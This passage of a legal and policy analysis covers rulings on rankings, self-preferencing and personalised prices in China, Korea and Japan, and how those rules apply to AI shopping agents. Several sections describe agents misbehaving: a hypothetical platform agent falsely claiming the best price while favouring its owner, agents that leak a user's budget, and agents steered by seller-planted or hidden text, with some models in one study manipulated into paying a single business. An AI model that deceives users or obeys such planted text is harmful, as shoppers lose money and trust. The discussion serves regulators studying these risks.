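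Trade secrets help explain why public entries are vague. Weibo's entry lists the factors in its formula but not their weights, and publishing the weights would help rivals and anyone trying to push a topic up the list. Disclosure is riskier for agents because sellers can respond directly to the agents' instructions. If an operator disclosed that its agent ignores products with fewer than 50 reviews, some sellers would buy enough reviews to qualify. Confidential filing is therefore reasonable for such details, and Article 29 of the Provisions protects them. But trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide commissions, since sellers already know what they pay.

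The filing number may also mislead shoppers. A company must display it prominently, and a government number beside an agent's name looks like official approval. For a recommendation algorithm, the number shows only that the company submitted a complete set of documents.

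## Bans on manipulated rankings and self-preferencing

Bans on manipulated rankings deal with how a ranking affects rivals and shoppers, whereas a filing records how the company describes it. The competition laws behind some of these bans also carry far larger fines. Most of the Korean disputes involve self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own goods or services above rivals' for reasons other than merit. China's biggest recent case concerned a travel site that gave hotels better placement if they stayed off competing sites. Whoever brings such a case has to prove a claim about software that only the platform can fully inspect.

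### China: a small ranking fine and a large antitrust one

Article 14 of the 2022 Provisions forbids services to use algorithms to block information, recommend it excessively, or manipulate topic lists and the order of search results. The same sentence mentions influencing online public opinion and evading official supervision. If those words limit the ban, it probably doesn't cover a marketplace that ranks its own products higher, because product rankings have little to do with public opinion. If they only add further offences, the marketplace is covered. The article also deals with fake accounts and "hot search" lists, so its drafters were probably thinking mainly of social media. The highest fine is 100,000 yuan, which is very little for a large marketplace.

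Article 15 bars services from using algorithms to restrict other online services unreasonably or to act as monopolists. It leaves punishment to other laws, mainly the Anti-Monopoly Law, which since 2022 has expressly barred dominant companies from using data, algorithms or platform rules to abuse their position. The fine for such abuse is 1% to 10% of a year's sales.

SAMR used the Anti-Monopoly Law against Trip.com Group, which runs the Ctrip booking site, on 25 July 2026. Trip.com had treated hotels differently by label since 2020, according to China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026). Hotels with a "special" label received more traffic and other benefits if they sold their online rooms only through Trip.com. Hotels with a "gold" label or none had to give Trip.com their lowest online price. Automated tools adjusted these hotels' prices to enforce this, and a hotel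 could lose traffic, its label or part of its booking deposit.

A lowest-price rule can stop a booking site from competing by taking a lower commission. Suppose a hotel needs 340 yuan a night after commission. It must charge 400 yuan on a site that takes 15%, but could charge about 370 on a site that takes 8%. If it did, the rule would force it to charge 370 on the first site too, leaving it 314.50 yuan there. The hotel will probably charge 400 on both, so guests on the second site gain nothing from its lower commission.

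SAMR confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains from Trip.com and fined it 3.521 billion yuan, a total of 5.179 billion yuan. The fine was 7.5% of the company's 2025 sales in China, the highest rate in any Chinese antitrust case against a platform. Trip.com also had to refund about 123 million yuan in deposits to hotels. The company said it accepted the ruling (Chen, 2026, *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty*) and later listed 19 corrective measures.

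SAMR opened the investigation in January 2026, after hotels and others complained in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). It finished in about six months. The case was probably easier to prove than a typical ranking case because SAMR did not have to work out what a fair hotel ranking would look like. The labels, contract terms and penalties showed that placement depended on a promise of exclusivity, which does not benefit guests. A marketplace can quietly favour its own goods without any such agreement.

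### Korea: the Naver case

Naver Shopping compares products from many online shops, including sellers on Naver's own marketplace, Smart Store, and on rival marketplaces. According to the legal directory IFLR1000, the KFTC found that Naver had altered its ranking algorithm between about February 2012 and August 2020 to favor Smart Store's sellers. The KFTC fined Naver 26.6 billion won, announcing its decision in October 2020 and issuing the formal order in January 2021.

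Joo reported in *Naver Prioritizes 'Own Shopping and Videos' via Artificial Search Algorithm* that Naver had multiplied scores for its own services by 1.5 and applied less favourable criteria to competitors. With that multiplier, a Smart Store kettle that scored 60 would rise to 90 and outrank a rival's kettle that scored 85. The KFTC also cited Naver's market share, which it said rose from 12.7% to 26.2% in three years.

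The KFTC's three legal grounds were abuse of a dominant position, unfair discrimination, and deceiving customers into choosing Naver over competitors. The Seoul High Court upheld all three in December 2022. A month later the KFTC issued guidelines stating that self-preferencing could break competition law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Cursory Overview of Self-Preferencing in Korea*.

The Supreme Court of Korea set aside the High Court's ruling on 16 October 2025 and sent the case back. It agreed that Naver had treated the two groups of sellers differently, but found no legal basis for requiring a dominant platform to treat other companies' goods and services as favorably as its own. To establish abuse of dominance, the KFTC had to prove that Naver intended to restrict competition and that its conduct was likely to do so, for instance by raising prices, reducing output or driving out strong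 rivals.

On the likely effect, the court noted that rival marketplaces made a relatively small part of their sales through Naver Shopping because most customers came to them directly. Their sales grew throughout the period, and strong newcomers entered the market. Smart Store grew faster, but the High Court should have asked whether this came from the ranking changes, a better service or the general growth of online shopping.

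The Supreme Court also criticised how the KFTC had shown intent. From the dozens of changes Naver had made to its algorithm, the KFTC had picked out five that helped Smart Store. Engineers improve search by trial and error, so some changes will favour the company by accident, and choosing only the favourable ones could misrepresent Naver's intent. That criticism seems statistically fair, though a deliberate 1.5 bonus would be strong evidence of intent if the rest of the record supported it.

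The question of deception matters most for shopping agents. The High Court had reasoned that a comparison service exists to find shoppers the best product, so any adjustment based on who ran the marketplace misled them. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a company may build its own values and business strategy into a ranking without publishing them, although the ranking can still be unlawful if it deceives shoppers. Naver had called its default order the "Naver Shopping ranking" and told users that it combined scores for relevance, popularity and trust. It also let them sort by price, date or number of reviews. The court concluded that ordinary shoppers could have understood that the default order did not simply measure product quality.

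Three weeks later, in a companion case over Naver's ranking of videos, the Supreme Court of Korea also sent back the part Naver had lost and dismissed the KFTC's appeal. In-hye Ko, a KFTC director responsible for platform policy, reportedly accused the court of "moving backwards from years of policy discussions about platform market power" in the shopping case. Yong Lim, a law professor at Seoul National University, read the shopping ruling more narrowly, as requiring evidence in each case instead of arguments from market structure. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* quotes both and agrees with Lim, partly because Naver faced stronger competition in Korea than Google did in the European case that had inspired the KFTC.

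The shopping case resumed at the Seoul High Court on 30 April 2026, as Lee (2026) reports in *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*. The Supreme Court found that the High Court's reasons were not good enough to show that Naver had acted unlawfully, but it did not find that Naver had acted lawfully.

### Coupang: business judgement or a promise of quality

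Coupang sells its own goods, including private brands, beside those of outside sellers. The KFTC described its 2024 case against Coupang, without naming the company, in a Korean submission for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025). From February 2019, Coupang gave at least 64,250 of its own products top placement. The KFTC found that Coupang's algorithm produced results from prices, reviews and the share of visitors who bought, and that the company then rearranged them at the last stage, a practice called "twiddling".

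Kwon, Seok and Yeom report in *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results for private brands* that the KFTC also accused Coupang of having employees review its private-brand goods. The provisional fine of 140 billion won rose to 162.8 billion in the final decision. On 5 September 2024, Coupang's private-brand subsidiary asked the Seoul High Court to cancel the fine, according to *Coupang appeals record $121 million fine for alleged search manipulation*. The KFTC also referred the case to prosecutors, who indicted Coupang on 1 May 2025.

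*Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* (Lee, 2026) reports on a June 2026 hearing in the appeal, which was still in progress. Coupang and the KFTC disagreed on whether a ranking should reflect the platform's business judgement or a product's objective quality, and each cited the Naver ruling in its favour.

Coupang's position is understandable. Supermarkets put their own brands at eye level, and nobody considers that deceptive. Every ranking also requires choices, such as how to weigh fast delivery against a lower price, so no single order is objectively correct. Like Naver, Coupang explained the criteria behind its default ranking and offered other ways to sort. The Naver ruling allows a company to pursue its own ranking strategy and keep it private.

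The KFTC's position is based on what the ranking leads shoppers to believe. Shoppers can see that a supermarket arranges its shelves, but an online ranking looks like something software worked out from the products. In the Naver case, the disclosed factors still appear to have affected the ranking, even if Smart Store also received a bonus. If Coupang told shoppers that price and reviews decided the order but put thousands of products at the top regardless, its explanation was false for those products. Reviews by employees would also have misled shoppers about the products themselves, whatever the order.

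This difference seems important enough for the KFTC to win on the deception ground despite the Naver ruling, provided the evidence shows that Coupang replaced the ordinary ranking rather than just adjusting it. Coupang will argue that the two are hard to tell apart, because a bonus large enough to beat every rival has the same result as a fixed first place.

### Japan: the Tabelog scores

Japan's best-known ranking case concerns Tabelog, a Kakaku.com site that uses an algorithm to turn diners' ratings into restaurant scores. Kakaku.com changed the algorithm in May 2019, and chain restaurants' scores fell. Hanryumura, which operates the Korean barbecue chain KollaBo, sued Kakaku.com for damages under the Antimonopoly Act.

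Hanryumura argued that Kakaku.com had abused a superior bargaining position. Japanese law forbids a company from imposing unfair disadvantages on a trading partner that depends on it, even if the company doesn't dominate a market. The Tokyo District Court accepted the argument in June 2022 and awarded Hanryumura 38.4 million yen. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment and dismissed the claim, holding that the change was not an abuse.

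Tabelog sells advertising and booking services, so it had no restaurants of its own to favour. The case was about whether a platform may change its scoring in a way that predictably hurts one group of businesses. After the appeal, a business hurt by such a change will probably have trouble recovering its losses in Japan unless it can show that the platform had no good reason for the change. Hanryumura at least had published scores that it could compare before and after a known date.

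METI staff had already considered whether to ban self-preferencing outright in an October 2022 discussion paper for a study group on platforms. The paper noted that self-preferencing sometimes benefits society and that research had not yet established exactly when. It found nobody who thought such conduct should be illegal in principle if officials could not tell in advance whether it was harmful. The open question was whether the accuser should have to prove harm or the platform should have to prove a benefit.

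| Case | Conduct alleged | Legal ground | Sum | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip.com, China | Traffic in return for exclusivity; enforced lowest prices | Abuse of dominance | 5.179 billion yuan, fine and confiscated gains together | Company accepted the ruling, July 2026 |
| Naver Shopping, South Korea | Ranking changes that favoured sellers on Naver's marketplace | Abuse of dominance, discrimination, deceiving customers | 26.6 billion won | High Court rehearing began April 2026 |
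| Coupang, South Korea | Own products placed at the top; reviews by employees | Deceiving customers | 162.8 billion won | Appeal hearing, June 2026 |
| Tabelog, Japan | Scoring change that lowered chain restaurants' scores | Abuse of superior bargaining position | 38.4 million yen in damages, later overturned | High Court dismissed the claim, January 2024 |

### The KFTC's experiment on shoppers

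In June 2026 the KFTC published an experiment on how much rankings influence what people buy, a question the Naver ruling had made more pressing. According to BKL's *KFTC Publishes Study on Algorithmic Self-Preferencing* (2026), a law firm's summary, the KFTC built an imitation online shop and recruited 3,072 people who had shopped online before. In the first session, the search results did not favour the shop's own products. In the second, the shop moved its own product to the top. This product was identical to a lower-ranked item except that it cost 10% more.

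The KFTC randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw no extra information, one saw a label on the shop's own products, one could read an explanation of the ranking criteria, and one had both the label and the explanation. The software recorded clicks, scrolling, sorting and use of filters.

The ranking had a very large effect. Herald Business reported that, between two sessions, the share of people who bought the shop's own product rose from 1% to 35%, while the share who bought the previous top product fell from 52% to 20%. People might have shopped differently in the second session for other reasons, but it's hard to think of one that would explain a rise of 34 percentage points. Participants made 51.7% of their purchases from the top five results and 94.6% from the first page.

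The remedies did little. The label raised purchases of the shop's own product by about 4.5 percentage points, perhaps because people took it as a sign of quality. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 768 people, and a difference between any two would need to be nearly 5 points to be unlikely to result from chance. The evidence is therefore stronger that the label failed to help than that it did harm.

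Only 10.7% of participants opened the explanation. Those who did were 18.4 percentage points less likely to buy the favoured product, but this may be because careful shoppers were more likely to open it and would have avoided an overpriced kettle anyway. Even if the explanation caused the whole difference, it would have reduced purchases by only about 2 points on average across everyone who could have read it. People who paid the extra 10% generally did not feel they had lost out, and they reported more satisfaction and more trust in the ranking.

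The results cast doubt on part of the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Naver case. The court relied on Naver's explanation of its ranking and on the other sort options, but about three-quarters of participants in the experiment never changed the sort order and about nine in ten never opened the explanation. Naver could answer that the legal test is what a shopper with ordinary attention would understand, and that a company has not deceived people who ignore what it tells them. The experiment was also an extreme case, because the favoured product was worse value than an identical one on the same site, whereas real own-brand goods are sometimes cheaper.

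BKL stresses that the study does not state the KFTC's legal position. But the KFTC said such experiments could help when algorithms are too opaque for it to prove cause and effect in the market, and that argument applies even more strongly to agents.

### An agent that favours its owner's shop

A platform-owned agent can favour its owner by searching only the owner's marketplace, or by searching several and preferring the owner's. Suppose a shopper asks a Korean marketplace's assistant to buy a kettle for under 50,000 won. It finds the same kettle for 45,000 won in its owner's shop and 41,000 won elsewhere, and buys from its owner.

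The Naver ruling seems to protect the marketplace in one respect, because the law does not require it to treat rivals equally. On deception, however, the ruling relied on an explanation of the ranking and on other ways to sort the results. An AI agent that recommends a single kettle has no list to sort, and many agents will not explain their choice unless asked. The closest substitute for sorting would be a button that shows the cheapest match from any shop, but few companies would want to offer one.

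An agent also tends to make claims that a search page does not. The heading "Naver Shopping ranking" implies fairly little. An assistant that replies "this is the best price I found" is stating a fact, and the statement is false if the software saw the kettle for 41,000 won. If the software looked only in its owner's shop, the statement is literally true, but a user would probably take it to cover other shops. This is a simpler form of the dispute over business judgement, because the company has put the promise into words. If the operator keeps the chat record, it would preserve the wording.

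The KFTC can also use the deception rule against any company, even one without a dominant position, and needs to show only a risk that customers will be misled. This helps with new agents, which will rarely dominate a market in their first years. The rule covers companies that draw customers to their own goods or services, and in the Naver case the courts accepted that this could include products sold by independent merchants on Smart Store. The rule is harder to apply to an outside agent. If OpenAI's Dots preferred one partner shop because that shop paid a higher commission, OpenAI would be steering customers to another company's goods, so the KFTC would have to argue that the purchase service itself was the product.

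In China, the Trip.com decision would apply most directly to an operator that made its agent's recommendations conditional on exclusivity. If the operator of a dominant assistant offered hotels more recommendations for leaving a rival assistant, SAMR could use much the same kind of evidence as in the Trip.com case. Biased recommendations that involved no such deal would be harder to punish. Article 14 might cover them, but the fine would be small.

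In its submission to the OECD, the KFTC warned that companies could design recommendation software to favour their own offerings or could manipulate the results, and that more advanced AI could help them shut out competitors. It proposed AI-based monitoring systems for particular industries.

### How agents choose

The KFTC measured the behavior of human shoppers, who look at the top of the page and rarely change the order. Two sets of experiments from 2025 suggest that AI agents have strong tendencies of their own, even though they can read a hundred listings without getting tired and might be expected to depend less on rankings.

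Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) and let agents based on several companies' models buy from it. They randomly varied products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and badges to measure the effect of each separately. Every model favoured the top row of the page, but different models preferred different columns. Like people, the agents favoured lower prices and higher ratings, though the strength of these preferences varied a great deal between models. They were less likely to pick a product marked "sponsored" and more likely to pick one with the platform's endorsement.

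These habits give marketplaces ways to influence an outside agent without controlling it. A marketplace could put its endorsement badge on its own brands. It could also detect which company's agent is visiting and place its own goods in the column that model picks from most often, which no human visitor would notice. If honestly labelling products as sponsored makes agents less likely to buy them, a marketplace also has a reason to leave the labels out of the data it sends to agents.

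*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research project, simulated a market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The best models came close to ideal purchases when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

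If agents in real markets tended to choose the first offer they received, a platform could favour its own shop just by letting it answer first. Suppose an assistant asks five shops for a price, and its owner's shop replies in a tenth of a second while the others take two seconds. There is no ranking, nobody has added a bonus to any score, and the owner could truthfully say that every shop received the same request. Regulators would have to look at timing, which none of the Asian cases has involved. Requiring the agent to wait a fixed time, collect all the offers and shuffle them before choosing could remove most of the problem.

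Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may be less likely to choose the first offer or the top row. A regulator would therefore need to rerun these tests on each new model, which it could do because position and timing are easy to vary at random. Allouah and colleagues also found that the most popular product could differ from one model to another and that demand sometimes concentrated on a few products. A kettle maker could therefore lose most of its sales to agents on the day an operator changes its model, without having changed anything itself. Unlike Hanryumura, it would have no published score to use as evidence if it sued.

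### Sellers who write for the agent

Sellers can also influence an agent's choice from outside through generative engine optimisation, writing or planting web content so that AI assistants will recommend a product. It resembles the older practice of search engine optimisation, and much of it is harmless, such as listing a kettle's capacity and weight in a form that software can read.

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024) found that rewriting a web page could raise its visibility in AI-written answers by up to 40%. When Allouah and colleagues let a seller's software make small changes to product descriptions, some products gained substantial market share although the products themselves had not changed. In *Magentic Marketplace*, businesses tried to manipulate customers' agents directly. Some models sent all their payments to the manipulating business, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet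 4 resisted every attempt.

The ranking bans are a poor fit for sellers who try to influence what an AI agent recommends. Article 14 of China's 2022 Provisions binds the service that runs the algorithm, so it would apply to Alibaba's Qwen but not to a kettle maker that plants articles for Qwen to read. The kettle maker would fall under China's advertising and unfair competition laws, which, like Article 21 of the Korean E-Commerce Act, mainly forbid false claims.

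A planted claim that a kettle won an award it never won is clearly false. Accurate text written to suit one model's tendencies is harder to fault, because it is much like ordinary marketing. Text meant only for the software, which a human visitor would never see, falls between the two. The better view is that it misleads the shopper through the agent, as a salesman misleads an employer by deceiving the assistant sent to buy office supplies, though a seller could argue that it told the shopper nothing. Courts in the three countries would probably accept that the shopper was misled, but the Korean test for deceiving customers depends on what an ordinary consumer would understand, and nobody has settled how it applies when software reads the text.

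Operators are better placed than regulators to limit manipulation, because they can see which pages their agent relied on and can test its resistance before release. An operator loses users if its agent buys poor products, but it may also sell services to the sellers who want to be recommended. If operators alone decide what counts as manipulation, they could treat independent optimisation as cheating while selling much the same result themselves.

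### What a regulator could prove

The KFTC could inspect Naver's ranking changes one by one because engineers had made them in code and kept a record. An agent's preference may come from a sentence in its standing instructions, such as "prefer our own store", which would be even better evidence than the 1.5 multiplier. But if the preference comes from training, nobody wrote it down, and even the operator may not know of it.

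A regulator can still test what the agent does. It could find products that a merchant sells at the same price and on the same terms in both the agent owner's marketplace and a rival's, and ask the agent to choose between the two offers. An unbiased agent should pick the owner's marketplace about half the time. With around 800 such requests, a regulator could reliably detect a rate of 55%. It would have to randomize the order of the offers, because otherwise a tendency to pick the top one could look like a preference for the owner.

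If the agent picks the owner's marketplace 70% of the time, the operator may say that the marketplace delivers faster or handles returns better. A regulator could check by asking the operator to rerun the same requests with the two marketplaces' names swapped. If the agent now mostly picks the marketplace carrying the owner's name, it favours the owner, but if it still mostly picks the one with better delivery terms, its preference is for something the user might reasonably want. The swap would miss less direct biases, such as a preference for a data format that only the owner's marketplace uses, unless the regulator varied the format as well.

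The Naver ruling also suggests how a regulator should present such results. The Supreme Court objected that the KFTC had chosen five changes out of dozens, and a regulator that ran fifty tests and reported the worst three would meet the same objection. The regulator should choose its questions in advance, test every version that the operator released in the period, and publish all the results. This requires old versions of the agent, which operators have no clear duty to keep, and an operator that rents its model may lose access to them.

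In Korea, abuse of dominance requires proof of harm to competition, and showing that an agent favours its owner does not prove that harm. Suppose agents make 5% of online purchases and the bias moves one in five of those from rivals to the owner's marketplace. That is 1% of all online purchases, and a court could easily conclude, as in the Naver case, that rivals have plenty of other customers. If agents made half of all online purchases, the same bias would move 10%. Competition law would therefore apply to the bias only once agents made a large share of purchases, when the owner's advantage might be hard to undo.

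Deception is easier to prove early on, since a single kind of false statement to users can be enough. A regulator could collect a few thousand answers that contain phrases such as "the cheapest" or "the best match" and check them against the offers the agent had seen. It would need a log of those offers, because otherwise the operator could claim that a cheaper product had not been available at the time.

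METI's unresolved question about who should prove what matters more for agents than it did for search pages, because the operator can rerun its agent with one thing changed and a regulator usually cannot. The regulator could be required to prove through testing that the agent's choices are biased, and the operator then to prove that the bias has a reason that benefits the user. Under the Naver ruling, the KFTC carries the whole burden of proof on abuse of dominance, so Korea would probably need legislation to make this change. The change could also mean slower deliveries for some users, because an operator unsure of its evidence might stop its agent from preferring its own marketplace even where that marketplace delivers sooner.

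## Limits on personalised prices and pressure to buy

Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them, which can be the same data used to rank the products they see. China bans hidden personalised pricing and software that leads people to spend excessively. Korea and Japan have no rule written for personalised prices, but both restrict false discounts and misleading purchase screens.

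### China's overlapping pricing rules

Personalised pricing sets a customer's price using what the seller knows about them, whereas dynamic pricing changes the price for everyone as conditions change. An airline uses dynamic pricing when it raises a fare as the plane fills up, and personalised pricing when it quotes one passenger more because she has paid high fares before. The legal scholar Wang Xiaoye (2026), in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, notes that sellers can rarely personalise prices for new customers because they know too little about them. The practice's Chinese nickname translates roughly as "big data fleecing the regulars".

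Article 21 of the 2022 Provisions forbids services that sell to consumers from using algorithms to give shoppers "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices and other terms based on their preferences, trading habits and similar characteristics. The article carries no fine of its own, but the privacy law has a similar ban with large fines. Neither text defines "unreasonable".

Two sets of rules that took effect in 2026 instead make legality depend on whether the shopper knew about the price difference. The first, which SAMR and the CAC announced in January, took effect on 1 February and governs the rulebooks that platforms write for their users. Article 31 of the official text, *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), bars a platform from using its rules to charge different prices for the same goods on the same terms without the consumer's knowledge. The penalty comes from the consumer protection law,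 which allows fines of up to ten times the illegal gains, or up to 500,000 yuan where there are none.

The same two regulators and the state planning agency issued the second set, the platform pricing rules, which run for five years from 10 April 2026. Article 15 covers hidden price differences based on "willingness to pay, ability to pay, consumption preferences, and consumption habits", in the translation in PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance*. The rules bind platforms, merchants, companies that sell through their own websites, and "other operators participating in the platform economy", a phrase that could include the operator of an outside agent.

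The January measures ban charging shoppers different prices only when the shoppers don't know about the difference. Some English reports, including Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026), describe the measures as a flat ban.

A company that openly personalises its prices could therefore comply with both 2026 rules and still break Article 21 if the price difference were unreasonable. Wang treats transparency as the main condition for a lawful price. Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2024), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, argue instead that any price gap that comes from processing a shopper's personal data is unreasonable, however small. On their reading, a notice would not make such a gap lawful. They point out that most gaps are only a few yuan, so a law that covered only large gaps would miss most of them.

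### Price differences that stay lawful

Wen and Zhu describe two groups of acceptable price differences. Some come from the market, such as taxi fares that rise at rush hour or prices that vary between cities. Others follow commercial customs that people accept, such as discounts for vulnerable groups, lower prices for paying at once rather than in instalments, or new-customer offers that last a reasonable time.

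Under the April rules, a platform must prominently disclose how prices vary between consumers and which factors affect a dynamic price, and must show any surcharge separately from the base price, according to Allen & Gledhill's *China’s new internet platform pricing rules* (2026). Cui Lili, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told Cheng in *China moves to rein in algorithmic pricing with new platform rules* that platforms might meet the disclosure rules while holding back what really affects prices. A notice that "prices may vary with account activity" would be accurate whether the difference was 1 yuan or 100.

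Coupons are the obvious way around the ban. Guo Ru, a product manager at a large Chinese internet company, told Sixth Tone that platforms might list one price but give new users larger coupons than existing users. The April rules count subsidies as pricing conduct, so they should cover coupons that software makes smaller for people predicted to buy anyway. Platforms would say they were running introductory offers, which would often be true.

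Guo also said that most platforms charge everyone the same price for a product, but recommend products at the price they estimate each shopper will accept. Someone who always sees 600-yuan headphones pays the same as anyone else for that pair, so there is no price difference for Article 21 to cover. This matters more with an agent that names only one product, because the user never sees the cheaper pairs.

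### How a shopper proves an unlawful price

The best-known Chinese case shows how hard it is to prove personalised pricing. In July 2020 a customer, Hu, who was a long-standing, high-tier member of Trip.com, booked a Hilton room through the site for nearly 2,900 yuan. When Hu checked out of the hotel, the invoice showed a room price of just under 1,400 yuan. Hu sued and won, and in January 2022 the Shaoxing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. Trip.com had to pay 6,045.48 yuan.

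The case is a weak precedent on data-driven price discrimination, though people often cite it as China's first judicial recognition of the practice. Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022) explains that the fraud was Trip.com's failure to tell Hu that another agent on its platform was selling the room. Wen and Zhu add that courts in such cases look at whether the price was far above the market price. Hu could compare the bill with the hotel's invoice and did not need to show that Trip.com had charged another member less.

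A customer in Changsha sued a delivery platform, alleging that it personalised its delivery fees, and lost. The platform showed that its fees changed over time, and the court held that orders placed at different moments were not comparable. Wen and Zhu argue that the platform should have had to explain why its fee changed. They propose that a shopper should only have to prove that the platform collected personal data and treated customers differently. The platform would then have to show a legitimate reason. That seems right, since only the platform can see how its software set the price.

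Their proposal leaves damages unresolved. A shopper's friend who paid 20 yuan less may also have paid an inflated price, so the difference between their bills can understate the shopper's loss.

It is also unclear how common personalised pricing is. In a survey by the Beijing consumers' association, over 80% of respondents believed they had experienced it, but people often mistake dynamic prices for personalised ones. Britain's competition authority told the OECD in 2018 that only 6% of the prices it checked differed between shoppers, by less than 1.6% on average. That check is now eight years old, and Wang notes that it covered few markets and varied only one characteristic of the shopper.

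The largest recent case is SAMR's investigation of Trip.com. It opened amid complaints that included personalised prices, according to Wang, but the findings that Xinhua reported in July 2026 all concern the company's treatment of hotels.

Shopping agents could make evidence of personalised pricing much easier to collect. An outside agent could request the price of the same hotel room for 50 users within the same minute. If 30 users got one price and 20 got a higher one, the Changsha court's objection about timing would no longer apply. The agent's operator would need a lawful basis for comparing its users' data, and the marketplace could refuse the agent's requests. A platform that runs its own agent would not have the same motive to look for price differences.

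### An agent that reveals its budget

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular pair of headphones for at most 800 yuan, and the agent passes this limit to the seller's software. The seller would accept 600 yuan and quotes 700 to agents that mention no budget, but it quotes this agent 780. The agent accepts because the price is within the limit. The user pays 80 yuan more than other shoppers, and the seller gets 180 of the 200 yuan between its minimum and the user's maximum.

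Article 15 of the April rules fits this case fairly well, because it names willingness to pay and applies however the seller learned it. The seller would reply that the buyer volunteered the budget. But the ban concerns how the seller uses the information, and neither the user nor the agent knows that others are paying 700. A better defence is that a negotiated sale and a sale at a standard quote do not have "the same transaction conditions". That defence would be strong if the two sides had really bargained, but weak if the seller's software simply took 20 off whatever budget it received.

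Article 21 applies less clearly, because a spending limit for one purchase is not a trading habit, though it may count as a similar characteristic. The privacy law applies only if the limit is personal information. A limit attached to a named account clearly is, but one sent without any identity may not be. Wen and Zhu argue that data revealing someone's traits as a consumer should count even after a company has removed the name.

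The privacy law may apply more directly to the agent's operator. Article 6 limits the use of personal data to what its purpose requires, and a seller needs an address to deliver headphones but not the buyer's maximum price. An agent could easily collect quotes first and then apply the limit without sharing it. Even a search filter set to "under 800" reveals the limit, so a careful agent would ask for a wider range and discard results above the limit itself.

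A marketplace that runs its own shopping agent can use a shopper's budget to personalise prices without sending that budget to another company. If a shopper tells the agent "up to 800" yuan for headphones and the marketplace also issues the coupons, it can list the headphones at 800 yuan for everybody, then give most shoppers 100 yuan off and this shopper only 20 yuan off. Regulators would have no message between two companies to find.

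In Korea and Japan the 780 quote is probably lawful in itself. But if the seller's software falsely replied that 780 was the lowest price it gave anyone, the reply would risk breaking the Korean E-Commerce Act's ban on using false information to close a deal.

### What a ban on personal prices costs

Rules against personalised prices can also remove discounts that some shoppers need. Suppose three people want the same headphones and will pay at most 620, 720 and 800 yuan, and the seller makes a profit at any price above 600.

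| Buyer's limit | What the buyer saves at a single price of 700 | Personalised price | What the buyer saves at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | Nothing, because the buyer can't afford it | 610 | 10 |
| 720 | 20 | 700 | 20 |
| 800 | 100 | 780 | 20 |
| All buyers | 120 | | 50 |
| Seller's profit | 200 | | 290 |

Personalised prices let the first buyer into the market, where they gain 10 yuan, and leave the second no worse off. The third, who has the highest limit, loses 80 yuan, so buyers as a group lose 70. A ban reverses these gains and losses and shuts the first buyer out.

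There is little evidence from real prices, and it comes from business customers. Wang describes an experiment by the Chicago economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra at ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site that had charged employers a flat 99 dollars a month. The site tried random prices, then set individual ones between 249 and 399 dollars, and its revenue rose 84%. The economists concluded that more than 60% of customers would pay less under personalised prices. This must mean less than the higher single price the site would otherwise have chosen, since every personalised price was above 99 dollars. Wang objects that the 60% comes from a model, and that the other 40% would feel cheated.

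Jiao Haitao (2025), in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径*, argues that competition law should judge personalised prices case by case because they may benefit people with little to spend. In Jiao's view, consumer law should ensure transparency and a way to opt out.

Requiring companies to charge everyone the same price may also weaken competition. *算法孪生*, an article from the University of Hong Kong's business school, warns that this can lead their algorithms into tacit collusion, where prices stay high without any agreement. A company under such a rule can win a rival's customer only by cutting the price for all its own customers, so it has less reason to try. The article compares China's 2020 rule for travel sites with a 2022 British rule that stops insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. It expects similar rules to have very different effects in the two markets, partly because travel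 sites sell largely the same rooms.

Disclosure avoids some of these drawbacks, and it may work better for agents than for people. In the KFTC's experiment, only about one shopper in ten opened the explanation of a ranking. An agent can read every pricing notice, get a second quote without logging in, and buy elsewhere if that quote is lower. That would help the 800-yuan buyer without taking away the other buyer's 610-yuan offer. But sellers would then have a strong reason to make their notices vague.

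### False discounts

A false discount misleads every shopper in the same way. The seller crosses out a price it never charged, or advertises a subsidy it can't show it paid. On 19 May 2026 the KFTC and the Korea Consumer Agency sent recommendations to four of Korea's largest online malls, Coupang, Naver, Gmarket and 11Street, after a two-month investigation into deceptive prices and discounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Fair Trade Commission issued improvement recommendations to correct deceptive pricing*. The recommendations impose no fines, so their effect depends on whether the malls expect harsher action to follow.

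China's April rules require accurate reference prices for discounts and clear terms for subsidies. They also bar platforms from showing a lower price on the home page than on the product page. Two months later, Beijing's market regulator summoned five platforms before the June sales. Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026) reports that Taobao had advertised a "10 billion yuan subsidy" without confirming that it had put in that much of its own money, and that Pinduoduo could not produce documents for a similar campaign. The April rules waive the penalty for minor, harmless breaches that a company corrects promptly.

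An agent that compares final prices across several shops should not be influenced by a crossed-out price, but it may still treat "60% off" as evidence of quality or report the saving to the user as fact. The rule on home-page prices matters more for agents than for people, because an agent may scan hundreds of listings, pick the cheapest and complete the order. A low price that rises on the next page can determine its choice before it has seen the real price.

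### Countdown clocks and preselected boxes

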